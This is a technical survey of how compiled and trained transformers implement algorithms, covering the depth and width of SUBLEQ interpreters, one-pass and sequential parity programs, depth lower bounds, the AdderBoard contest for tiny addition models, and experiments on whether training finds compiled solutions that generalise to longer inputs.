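A program's longest chain of dependent steps determines how many layers it needs. Steps that don't depend on each other can share a layer, so Loom computes the branch flag and the next address in the same layer.

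Reads are the hardest part of the chain to shorten, because a head's query must exist before the head runs. SUBLEQ has three attention steps in a row: fetching an instruction, using the addresses in it to fetch two numbers, and writing the result. Giannou and colleagues' network therefore uses attention in three of its nine layers. Loom, which can also follow pointers, uses it in four of its eight.

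The remaining layers do arithmetic, and extra hidden units can replace some of them. A feed-forward sub-layer receives all the variables at its position, so a wide enough one can look up any function of categorical variables in one step. ALTA's interpreter does this for subtraction and needs only three passes per instruction.

Even three may be more than necessary. By the second pass, the interpreter has both the operands and the jump target, so it could select the next instruction in the same pass. But each rule would then need more conditions, and the number of rules would grow even more.

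### What sets the width

In ALTA, each variable takes up dimensions for its possible values, and each rule takes up a hidden unit. In machines with addressable memory, the encoding of addresses matters most. There are three ways to encode 1,024 positions:

- A one-hot encoding takes 1,024 dimensions. A match scores 1 and everything else scores 0.
- A binary encoding with −1 and 1 takes ten dimensions. A match scores 10 and the next best address scores 8.
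- Points on a circle take two dimensions. A match scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.99998.

The circle is the narrowest but needs the most precision. In bfloat16, 0.99998 would round to 1. Giannou and colleagues describe the same tradeoff between width and precision in their own machine, whose width grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They attribute this growth to the binary addresses and say that higher precision could avoid it.

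Loom needs a width of $9\log n + 8N + 1$ for $n$ columns and $N$-bit integers. Doubling the number of columns therefore adds only nine dimensions. Going from 8-bit to 32-bit integers would add 192, for a total of 347.

### Parity in one layer

A program can trade depth for width, as two programs for computing parity show. The sequential ALTA program has seven rules and takes $N-1$ passes for a sequence of $N$ positions. Shaw and colleagues' Sum + Modulo program takes one pass, whatever the length.

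It counts the ones by Tracr's method, using a START token as the marker, so its head outputs $1/(w+1)$ for $w$ ones. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the head selects START and the three ones and outputs ¼. The feed-forward sub-layer recovers the count, $4 - 1 = 3$, and sets `parity` to 1 because 3 is odd. Every position gets the parity of the whole input, whereas the sequential program gives each position the parity of the bits up to that point.

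ALTA can't calculate a remainder, so its parity program lists the possible counts. Shaw and colleagues report 31 rules for training inputs of up to 20 bits. In the program listing, `parity` starts at 0, so only the ten odd counts from 1 to 19 need a rule that changes it. The other 21 rules clear the head's output, one for each count from 0 to 20. The total doesn't include the hidden units that sort the average into buckets.

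For 1,024 bits, the two programs compare as follows:

| | Sequential | Sum + Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1,024 | 1 |
| Rules | 7 | 1,537 |
| Rules evaluated per position over the whole run | 7,168 | 1,537 |
| Smallest difference between values | 1 | About 0.000001 |

The averages also limit how many ones Sum + Modulo can count in a given number format. The values of $1/(w+1)$ stay distinct up to about 180 ones in bfloat16 and about 12 million in 32-bit numbers. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the limit, so the number of bits has to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

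A construction by Chiang and Cholak (2022) avoids the list of counts. According to Shaw and colleagues, it has two layers and a fixed set of parameters apart from its position encodings. It first computes a sum with attention, then uses separate heads for even and odd positions instead of computing a remainder. It too needs precision that grows with input length, whereas the sequential program does not because all its variables are binary.

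### Doubling the reach with every pass

A program can carry out many dependent steps in fewer passes than there are steps. Suppose each position holds a pointer to another position, and the task is to follow several pointers in a row. In each pass, every position can replace its pointer with the one stored at the position it points to. This doubles the reach of every pointer, whereas following one pointer per pass extends it by only one step.

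| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Starting from position 3, the original pointers lead to 5, 1, 4 and 2. After two passes, position 3 points directly to 2, four steps away. Each pass needs one head, which uses the pointer as its query, the position number as its key and the pointer stored at that position as its value. Each pass doubles the number of steps covered, so ten passes cover 1,024 steps.

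*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that transformers can solve a multi-step lookup task with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

Parity works the same way if each position starts with a pointer to its left neighbour. In every pass, each position XORs its parity with the parity at the position it points to, then doubles how far left it points.

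The method also extends to regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol acts as a function that maps every state to a next state. Parity, for example, needs two states, and a 1 swaps them while a 0 leaves them unchanged. Composing these functions gives the same result however they are grouped, so the network can first combine the functions for neighbouring symbols, then those for neighbouring pairs, and so on. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with logarithmic depth can recognise every regular language, even if they repeat the same layers.

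This shortcut doesn't work for arbitrary programs. To combine two stretches of a SUBLEQ program, the network would need a table listing the state that each stretch produces from every possible starting state of the machine. Even a machine with 100 memory cells has far too many states for such a table.

### Proofs that fewer layers are not enough

Lower bounds are easiest to prove for restricted models. In the sequential parity program with relative positions, every head reads only the left neighbour, so the last of $N$ positions cannot depend on the first in fewer than $N-1$ passes, whatever the weights. The proof fails if heads can attend anywhere, and Sum + Modulo then needs only one pass.

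For unrestricted heads, a proof can count how much information reaches a position. Suppose that a text lists the mother of each of 1,000 people and, separately, the teacher of each possible mother. The question at the end asks for the teacher of one person's mother. In a single layer, the last position attends to the list of teachers before it has received the mother's name. What it gets from that list must therefore be enough to answer for every possible mother, so it has to contain the entire list, or

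$$1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

A head with 64 dimensions delivers 64 numbers and a total attention weight, which at 16 bits each come to 1,040 bits. A single layer therefore needs at least ten heads to find the mother's teacher. With two layers, the first can find the mother and the second can find her teacher. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove the single-layer limit in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*.

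With more layers the argument gets much harder, because positions can exchange partial results. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, were the first to prove such a bound without relying on an unproven conjecture. The table compares it with other limits:

| Result | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn (2020), *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* | Parity for inputs of any length with a fixed number of layers | Each head attends to a single position |
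| Peng and colleagues | Two dependent lookups among $n$ items in one layer | The heads together deliver fewer than $n \log n$ bits |
| Chen and colleagues | $L$ dependent lookups in $L$ layers, unless the width grows as a power of the input length | Positions see only earlier positions, and $L$ is fixed |
| Sanford and colleagues | $k$ dependent lookups with fewer than on the order of $\log k$ layers | A conjecture about parallel computers, and limited width |
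| Merrill and Sabharwal | All regular languages with a fixed number of layers | A standard conjecture in complexity theory, and limited precision |

The conjecture in the last row also limits shortcuts for automata. In 2022, Liu and others found shallow transformers for certain automata. Discussing this work, Giannou and colleagues note that such shortcuts can't exist for all automata unless complexity classes that are widely believed to differ are the same.

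Each bound covers only the compiled models that meet its assumptions. Hahn's limit doesn't apply to Sum + Modulo, whose head averages over many positions. Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to ALTA, Loom or the machines of Giannou and colleagues, because every position in them can attend to every other. It does apply to a single pass of a model whose positions can't attend to later tokens, such as Percepta's interpreter. Such a model can get around the bound by generating intermediate results as tokens.

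These bounds describe how depth or width must grow for very long inputs. They leave out the constants that distinguish one small machine from another, so none of them shows that a SUBLEQ machine needs eight or nine layers.

### The smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers

People have competed to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Papailiopoulos started by asking two coding agents to train one. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. His leaderboard, AdderBoard, has since collected much smaller models, some with trained weights and others with weights set by hand.

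A model qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must have an attention layer and generate the answer one token at a time, and the code around it can't contain any logic specific to addition. The table gives a selection as of April 2026:

| Model | Weights | Parameters | Layers | Width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lokimorty | Set by hand | 10 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| alexlitz | Set by hand | 36 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
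| tbukic | Trained | 62 | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| staghado | Trained | 122 | 1 | 3 | 99.95% |
| Claude Code's first model | Trained | 6,080 | 2 | 16 | 100% |

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reports an even smaller trained model with 57 parameters, which the April leaderboard doesn't include.

One layer is enough here because each model runs once per output digit, so it executes about eleven layers in total. If the model writes the lowest digit first, it doesn't have to pass a carry through several layers. It can find the carry from the previous pair of digits, $a$ and $b$, and the digit $s$ that it wrote for them. That pair produced a carry exactly when $a + b > s$. For 7 + 5, for example, the model writes 2 or 3, and 12 is greater than both. For 3 + 5, it writes 8 or 9, and 8 is not greater than either.

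The contest also shows how easily people mistake the smallest known size for a minimum. AdderBoard's notes mention that several participants saw accuracy fall sharply at around 800 parameters while training, but later models needed less than a tenth of that. Zarechnev calls 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor", based on the best hand-set models in his comparison, but the leaderboard now includes a hand-set model with 10.

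### What the parameter counts leave out

AdderBoard counts each shared parameter once and ignores fixed position encodings, which favors models that generate many weights from a few numbers. Zarechnev's model places the ten digits on an arc of a circle, so three parameters replace a table of 20. It also uses one matrix of ten numbers for three different purposes. Its positions follow a fixed formula, whose constants, such as 3.5 and 0.15, are not counted. The model has 57 parameters by this count, but it would have more than 120 if the digit table, the positions and the three uses of the matrix were written out separately.

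*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* gives several parameter counts for a 36-parameter model with hand-set weights. Counting every nonzero entry gives 95. Leaving out identity matrices gives 36, and reusing part of the digit embeddings would reduce that to 28. With different position encodings and embeddings left uncounted, the total could fall to about 12.

Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a rival contest. Each shared parameter still counts once, but frozen parameters and most other stored numbers count too. A constant in the model's code could still go uncounted if the program never stores it as a parameter or buffer.

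The same ambiguity affects larger compiled models. Only about 8,000 of Loom's 4.7 million parameters are nonzero, so either number could describe its size.

Precision also matters, because one high-precision number can replace several low-precision ones. The 36-parameter model stores the entire sum in a single number. Its position bias makes attention fall by a factor of ten with each step, which supplies the powers of ten needed to add all the digits at their proper scale. The model then subtracts the answer digits it has already written.

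The model chooses the next digit $d$ for which $d + ½$ times the current power of ten is closest to the remainder. For 47 + 38, the remainder is 85. At the tens place, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 give 75, 85 and 95, so the model writes 8. That leaves 5 for the last digit, where the candidates 4 and 5 give 4.5 and 5.5. These are equally close to 5, so the model has to break the tie by choosing the larger digit.

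This avoids carries, but the number must be exact to the last digit. The sum of two ten-digit numbers can approach 20 billion, and 32-bit floating-point numbers near 15 billion are 1,024 apart, so the model uses 64-bit numbers. ALTA's addition program is much larger, but it only needs enough precision to tell 0 from 1.

Some of the savings also come from the choice of architecture. The contest doesn't count the factor of ten in the position bias, although it arguably should, according to the article. The leading ten-parameter model uses a position encoding that repeats every 19 tokens, which the contest also doesn't count. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, adds a short convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens with fixed weights. After training, its weights for successive digits had a ratio of roughly 1:10:100. Liu admits that this design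 may be overfitted to addition.

The 99% threshold allows another kind of saving. Suppose a model writes the highest digit first and checks only the next three digits for a carry. It makes a mistake only when all three pairs add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right. With random numbers, this affects at most about 0.34% of sums. The model would also get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. Both contests include ten difficult cases of this sort, but Paradigm requires only 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so the model could fail all ten and still qualify.

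## Whether training finds the programs that compilers can write

ALTA can compile a parity program into one fixed set of weights that works for sequences of any length. Gradient descent, given only inputs and answers, may instead find weights that fit the training examples but fail on longer sequences. Shaw and colleagues built two tools for investigating such failures. One trains a network on every intermediate step of a program, and the other finds the parts of a program that never run on the training examples.

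### Training on intermediate states

In trace supervision, the ALTA interpreter runs a program on every training input and records the values of the variables at each position before and after each feed-forward sub-layer. Each recorded pair becomes a training example, and the sub-layer is trained to produce the second set of values from the first. For parity, the input [1, 0, 1] takes two passes over three positions, so it gives six examples.

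Shaw and colleagues train only the feed-forward sub-layer this way, using squared error as the loss. The compiler supplies the attention heads and embedding tables, so the network has to learn the program's rules but not how to move information between positions.

If a network succeeds when trained with traces but fails when trained with final answers alone, the training inputs contain enough information about the rules, and the difficulty is discovering the intermediate steps. If it also fails with traces, the training inputs or a design choice such as the position encoding may leave some rules undetermined.

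### Rules that the training data never test

A rule set is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change the output for at least one recorded state.

Suppose every training input for parity contains at most one 1. The program then never uses the rule that changes `parity` from 1 to 0, so deleting this rule changes nothing in training, but the program would give the wrong answer for "11".

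A condition can also be unnecessary on the training inputs. If they all have two bits, the left neighbour has always finished, so `done_left` = 1 always holds. Without this condition, the program would fail on "111", because the last position would read its neighbour's original bit on the first pass and compute 1 XOR 1 = 0, when the correct parity is 1.

To predict how well a trained network will generalise, Shaw and colleagues remove the rules that the training inputs don't use, replace the starting values for unseen tokens and positions with defaults, and test the resulting program. This prediction requires no training. They don't search for unnecessary conditions in the remaining rules.

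### Two theorems about local optima

The theorems concern the loss

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \big\lVert f_\theta(z_n) - f_{\hat\theta}(z_n)\big\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

where $z_n$ are the recorded states, $\hat\theta$ are the compiled weights and $\theta$ are the weights in training. The sum measures the errors in the sub-layer's output. The last term is a penalty equal to $\alpha$ times the total absolute size of all weights and biases.

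The compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local optimum if any small change to a single weight or bias raises the loss. Shaw and colleagues state two results:

- **Theorem 1:** If the rule set is not minimal, the compiled weights are not such an optimum.
- **Theorem 2:** If the rule set is minimal and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, they are.

The argument for Theorem 2 starts from the fact that the compiled weights make no errors. Shrinking a weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ saves $\alpha\varepsilon$ in the penalty, so it must cause an error of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. There are four kinds of parameter to check:

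- A weight of 0 can only move away from 0, which raises the penalty.
- A nonzero weight in $W_2$ writes a rule's change. At least one training state activates the rule, since otherwise it would be removable, and changing the weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the output for that state by $\varepsilon$.
- Raising a rule's bias slightly activates its hidden unit in states where exactly one condition fails. Lowering the bias weakens the unit when the rule applies. If the rule set is minimal, the training data contain both kinds of state.
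- A weight of 1 in $W_1$ represents a condition. Lowering it weakens the unit when the rule applies, and raising it increases the penalty.

The argument for Theorem 1 is that if a rule never applies in training, its weights in $W_2$ don't affect any training output, so shrinking them lowers the penalty without causing training errors.

The same claim in the printed proof about the weight of an unnecessary condition is incorrect if nothing else changes. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.9 reduces the hidden unit's value from 1 to 0.9 whenever the rule applies. Also raising the bias by 0.1 restores the value to 1, and both changes lower the penalty. The training data therefore do not determine these parameters, but testing one parameter at a time can fail to show this.

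The theorems don't show that training from random weights will reach the compiled ones. Other optima may exist, and even at a strict coordinate-wise optimum, changing two weights slightly at the same time may lower the loss. The theorems also assume one hidden unit per rule, whereas the networks in the experiments had hidden layers of 128 or 4,096 units.

### Parity beyond the training lengths

Shaw and colleagues tested the two sequential parity programs and Sum + Modulo, which counts the ones in a single pass. They trained on sequences of up to 20 bits and measured accuracy on sequences of 21 to 40 bits:

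| Program | Compiled model | Minimal version | Trained on traces, 21–40 bits | Trained on traces, more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | 100% | Works at every length | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, absolute positions | 100% | Fails beyond 20 bits | 52% | 51% |
| Sum + Modulo | 100% | Fails beyond 20 ones | 78% | 50% |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. All three trained networks were perfect on sequences of up to 20 bits. On longer sequences, each failed where the minimal version of its program fails.

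In the version with relative positions, the feed-forward sub-layer receives only four binary variables, and short sequences already produce every combination of them that occurs in longer ones. With absolute positions, the dimensions for positions after the 20th are never active in training, so the network has no examples of how to process those positions. Sum + Modulo can handle a 35-bit sequence with 12 ones because that count occurred in training, but it has no rule for 21 ones.

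Shaw and colleagues then trained eight ordinary transformers on final answers alone. The models had 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions. All reached 100% on sequences of up to 20 bits. On longer sequences, the models with relative positions scored 54% to 65%, and those with absolute positions scored 49% to 52%.

Relative positions improved accuracy only on long sequences with no more ones than the training sequences had. Soon after the number of ones passed 20, each model gave the same answer to every sequence, so its accuracy alternated between 0% and 100% as the number of ones changed between odd and even.

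This resembles the minimal version of Sum + Modulo. One of the eight models had 40 shared layers and relative positions, which in principle is enough for the sequential program on these inputs. It scored 54% on the longer sequences, while its eight-layer counterpart scored 65%.

### Seven rules or 31

Training might favour simple solutions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed that transformers are likely to generalise on a task if a short program can solve it in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The number of transition rules in an ALTA program is another possible measure of simplicity.

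The trained models behaved like Sum + Modulo, although the sequential program does better by that measure. Its minimal version has seven rules, compared with 31 for Sum + Modulo. Shaw and colleagues conclude that, at least in this case, training does not favour programs with fewer rules, and suggest that it may favour programs that need fewer layers, such as Sum + Modulo.

The result is good evidence against rule count as the explanation, but weaker evidence for layer count. The two programs also differ in width and in the precision they need, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth. Similar errors also don't prove that the trained models count ones internally. The figure of 31 partly reflects ALTA's need to list every count, whereas a trained network might recognise odd numbers another way.

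### SCAN with hundreds of layers

The SCAN program, which parses commands with a stack, could generalise from far less data than the full benchmark contains. Its minimal version solves every test example in the hardest splits. In the length split, test examples are longer than training examples. In the three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, test commands combine familiar words in ways that differ as much as possible from the training commands.

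The minimal addition program generalises in the same way. If the training inputs have at most three digits, the rules the program applies to them are enough to add numbers of any length.

Since the SCAN program needs up to 512 layers, Shaw and colleagues trained models with as many as 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers. The encoder processes the command, and the decoder generates the actions. The table shows test accuracy for models with shared weights and relative positions:

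| Layers in each half | Length split | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 16 | 9% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| 64 | 7% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 256 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

No other configuration exceeded 13% on any split. Models without shared weights had at most 64 layers in each half because larger ones didn't fit in memory.

Every model fitted the training set, including those with two layers, so a shallow solution for the training commands exists. Training did not find a better one in the deeper models. The comparison with the compiled program is inexact because that program uses only an encoder, with extra positions reserved for its stack and tree, whereas the trained models had to learn how to store intermediate results. Shaw and colleagues report trace-supervised training only for parity, so it is unclear whether traces would have helped with SCAN.

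### Looking for the shortest description

Another way to measure simplicity is in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a list of inputs, and the sender has to transmit the answers. The sender can transmit a model first and then whatever information the receiver needs in addition to the model's predictions. The total length is

$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) \;-\; \log_2 p(Y \mid X, h).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the model, where $\alpha(h)$ is the probability that both sides assigned to the weights $h$ in advance. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the answers $Y$, given the inputs $X$ and the model. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model has the smallest total. A complicated model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the answers than it takes to encode.

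The result depends on how the two sides assign probabilities to weights. A poor choice could give a simple algorithm a long description. In 2025, Shaw and colleagues proved that a suitable choice exists for transformers. With that choice, as the number of layers and the context length grow, the minimum total length comes within a constant of the best that any code of this kind can achieve, whatever the dataset.

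The proof relies on the compiled Turing machine. The compiler can turn a program of $|z|$ bits into weights that compute the same function and can be described in $|z|$ bits plus a constant for the interpreter.

Gradient descent also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. Shaw and colleagues prove that a loss based on Gaussian mixtures, which are probability distributions with several peaks, can have the same guarantee. Weights that cluster around a few values need few bits to describe under such a distribution, and compiled weights have only a few distinct values.

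For any particular dataset, the constant may be larger than the savings, and the guarantee covers only the minimum of the loss, which training may never find. The parity experiment separates these two problems:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Cost of the model in bits | Cost of the training answers in bits | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
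| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled with ALTA | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three models reached 100% on the training set. Under the new objective, the compiled solution was about 3,200 times shorter than the one found from random weights. The objective therefore ranked the two solutions correctly, but the optimiser didn't find the better one.

Transmitting the parity of a sequence by guessing takes one bit, so using the 870-bit model makes the total message shorter once there are more than 870 answers to transmit. The other model would need about 2.8 million answers.

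Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller test, where a two-layer network only had to reproduce its input. Training from random weights also failed to find a short description there. The mixture had collapsed into a single peak, so it no longer favoured weights that cluster around several exact values.

### Learning arithmetic from its individual rules

Training can provably find an exact algorithm if the training data consist of the algorithm's rules. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width. The networks have no attention, and a loop feeds each output back in as the next input.

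Each training example is a template that maps the values of a few bits to the output they should produce. In binary addition, some templates add the two bits at one position and others pass a carry to the next. To compute 1 + 1, the network writes a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1, then moves the carry one place to the left and adds it there. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 templates, although there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible pairs.

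An actual input matches several templates at once, and the network has never seen them together. Back de Luca and colleagues encode the templates as perpendicular vectors, so that they interfere as little as possible. For bit $i$ of the output, the average prediction after training is then

$$\mu_i = w_1 m_i + w_0 u_i, \qquad w_1 > 0,\quad w_0 \le 0.$$

Here, $m_i$ is the number of matching templates that set the bit to 1, and $u_i$ is the number of non-matching templates that do. If the bit should be 0, no matching template sets it to 1, so $\mu_i$ is zero or negative. If the bit should be 1, one matching template contributes $w_1$, and $\mu_i$ is positive as long as $u_i$ is less than $-w_1/w_0$. For addition, that limit is at least 4 and $u_i$ is at most 1. The network can therefore remove the errors after every step by rounding positive values to 1 and all others to 0.

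The formula gives the average over many random initialisations, and a single network can deviate from it. The proof therefore uses the average output of multiple independently trained networks. For addition and multiplication, the number of networks required grows with the square of the number of bits.

The theorem also covers the instruction SBN (subtract and branch if negative), which is closely related to SUBLEQ. A network trained on the SBN templates can execute any SBN program that fits in its memory. A larger memory requires training a new network.

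The training data already contain the complete algorithm, broken into steps, so this result resembles trace supervision more than learning from answers. Back de Luca and colleagues list the need for explicit instructions as a limitation. They checked permutation, addition and multiplication by calculating the average predictions, but trained networks only for permutation, which rearranges the bits of a number.

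### Matching the passes to the input

The parity models that Shaw and colleagues trained on final answers ran the same number of layers for every input. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) also supervised only the final answer, but let the number of passes depend on the problem. They describe parity, addition and copying as repeated applications of a RASP-L program, and report that their models generalise better to longer inputs than their baselines do.

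This shows that a network trained only on answers can avoid the parity failure, but the number of passes gives it information about how many steps the algorithm should take.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined what such networks learn. In its main task, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, such as a person's mother and then her teacher. The networks trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens (at most 11 relations) and never saw the intermediate entities.

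One network, trained with the method of Fan and colleagues, kept the current entity at the position where it later gave the answer and applied the next relation on each pass. Liang and colleagues could read the correct entity from that position on every pass, even for inputs of 15 tokens. When they replaced the entity with one from another example, the network applied the next relation to the replacement.

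The network also marked which relations it had already used, much as a program counter keeps track of instructions. At the 14th relation of 20-token inputs, Liang and colleagues replaced the "unused" state with the "used" state, and that step's accuracy fell to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between the two states, measured at earlier positions, restored it to 93.8%.

A second network was trained with a number of passes that did not depend on the input's length. Its intermediate entities appeared one after another along the sequence, each at the position of the relation that produced it. This resembles ALTA's sequential parity program, where each position continues from its left neighbour's result. Training on answers alone can therefore produce step-by-step algorithms similar to the ones people compile.

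### Errors that a trained loop doesn't remove

The learned algorithms are less reliable than compiled ones over many steps. On 30-token inputs, the first network averaged 5.5% accuracy at relations 12 to 19. Replacing its state at the answer position with the state from a 20-token version of the same input raised accuracy to 83.6%, so the rules still worked but the stored state had deteriorated.

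Compiled machines such as Loom correct their state by rounding it on every pass. Liang and colleagues found no comparable correction in the trained networks, which rarely recovered once a step went wrong. If each step fails independently 1% of the time, about 37% of 100-step computations finish without an error.

Correct answers on longer inputs also don't prove that a network follows the intended steps. In another task, the intended steps are to repeatedly multiply a number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by $M$. With $M = 50$, multiplying by 10 gives a result that depends only on the old number's remainder after division by 5, so a network can ignore everything else about the old number. The first network generalised to longer inputs with this modulus, but most of the intermediate numbers were hard to recover from its states. It did not generalise with the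 prime moduli 19 and 29, where this kind of shortcut isn't available.

### Why more passes can make the answer worse

Extra passes are harmless for the compiled parity program because finished positions no longer change. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a trained loop may lack this property. Its network must decide which nodes of a graph are connected. The network repeats a single attention layer with no softmax or feed-forward sub-layer, so it is simple enough to analyse exactly.

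After $t$ passes, the network's state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

The matrix $P$ spreads information from each node to its neighbours, so $P^{3^t}$ spreads it $3^t$ steps. All entries of $E$ are equal, so all nodes look connected. The learned number $\gamma$ determines how much of the graph's structure remains.

An exact algorithm would have $\gamma = 1$. Training with a fixed number of passes gives a slightly smaller value if information has not spread completely through the training graphs by the last pass. Reducing the graph-dependent part then lowers the average error at that depth, but every further pass reduces it more. Suppose that the factor in front of the brackets is 0.91 after the three passes used in training:

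| Passes | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

Yang and colleagues trained a network with three passes on rows of four nodes, then tested it on rows of 16. It identified every connection correctly with six passes, but failed with fewer or more. Additional passes help at first because information reaches more distant nodes, but eventually the network loses the graph's structure and predicts connections that don't exist.

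Training with more passes brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of depths that work. It can also make training much slower, because if $\gamma$ starts below 1, the factor becomes tiny after many passes and leaves almost no gradient.
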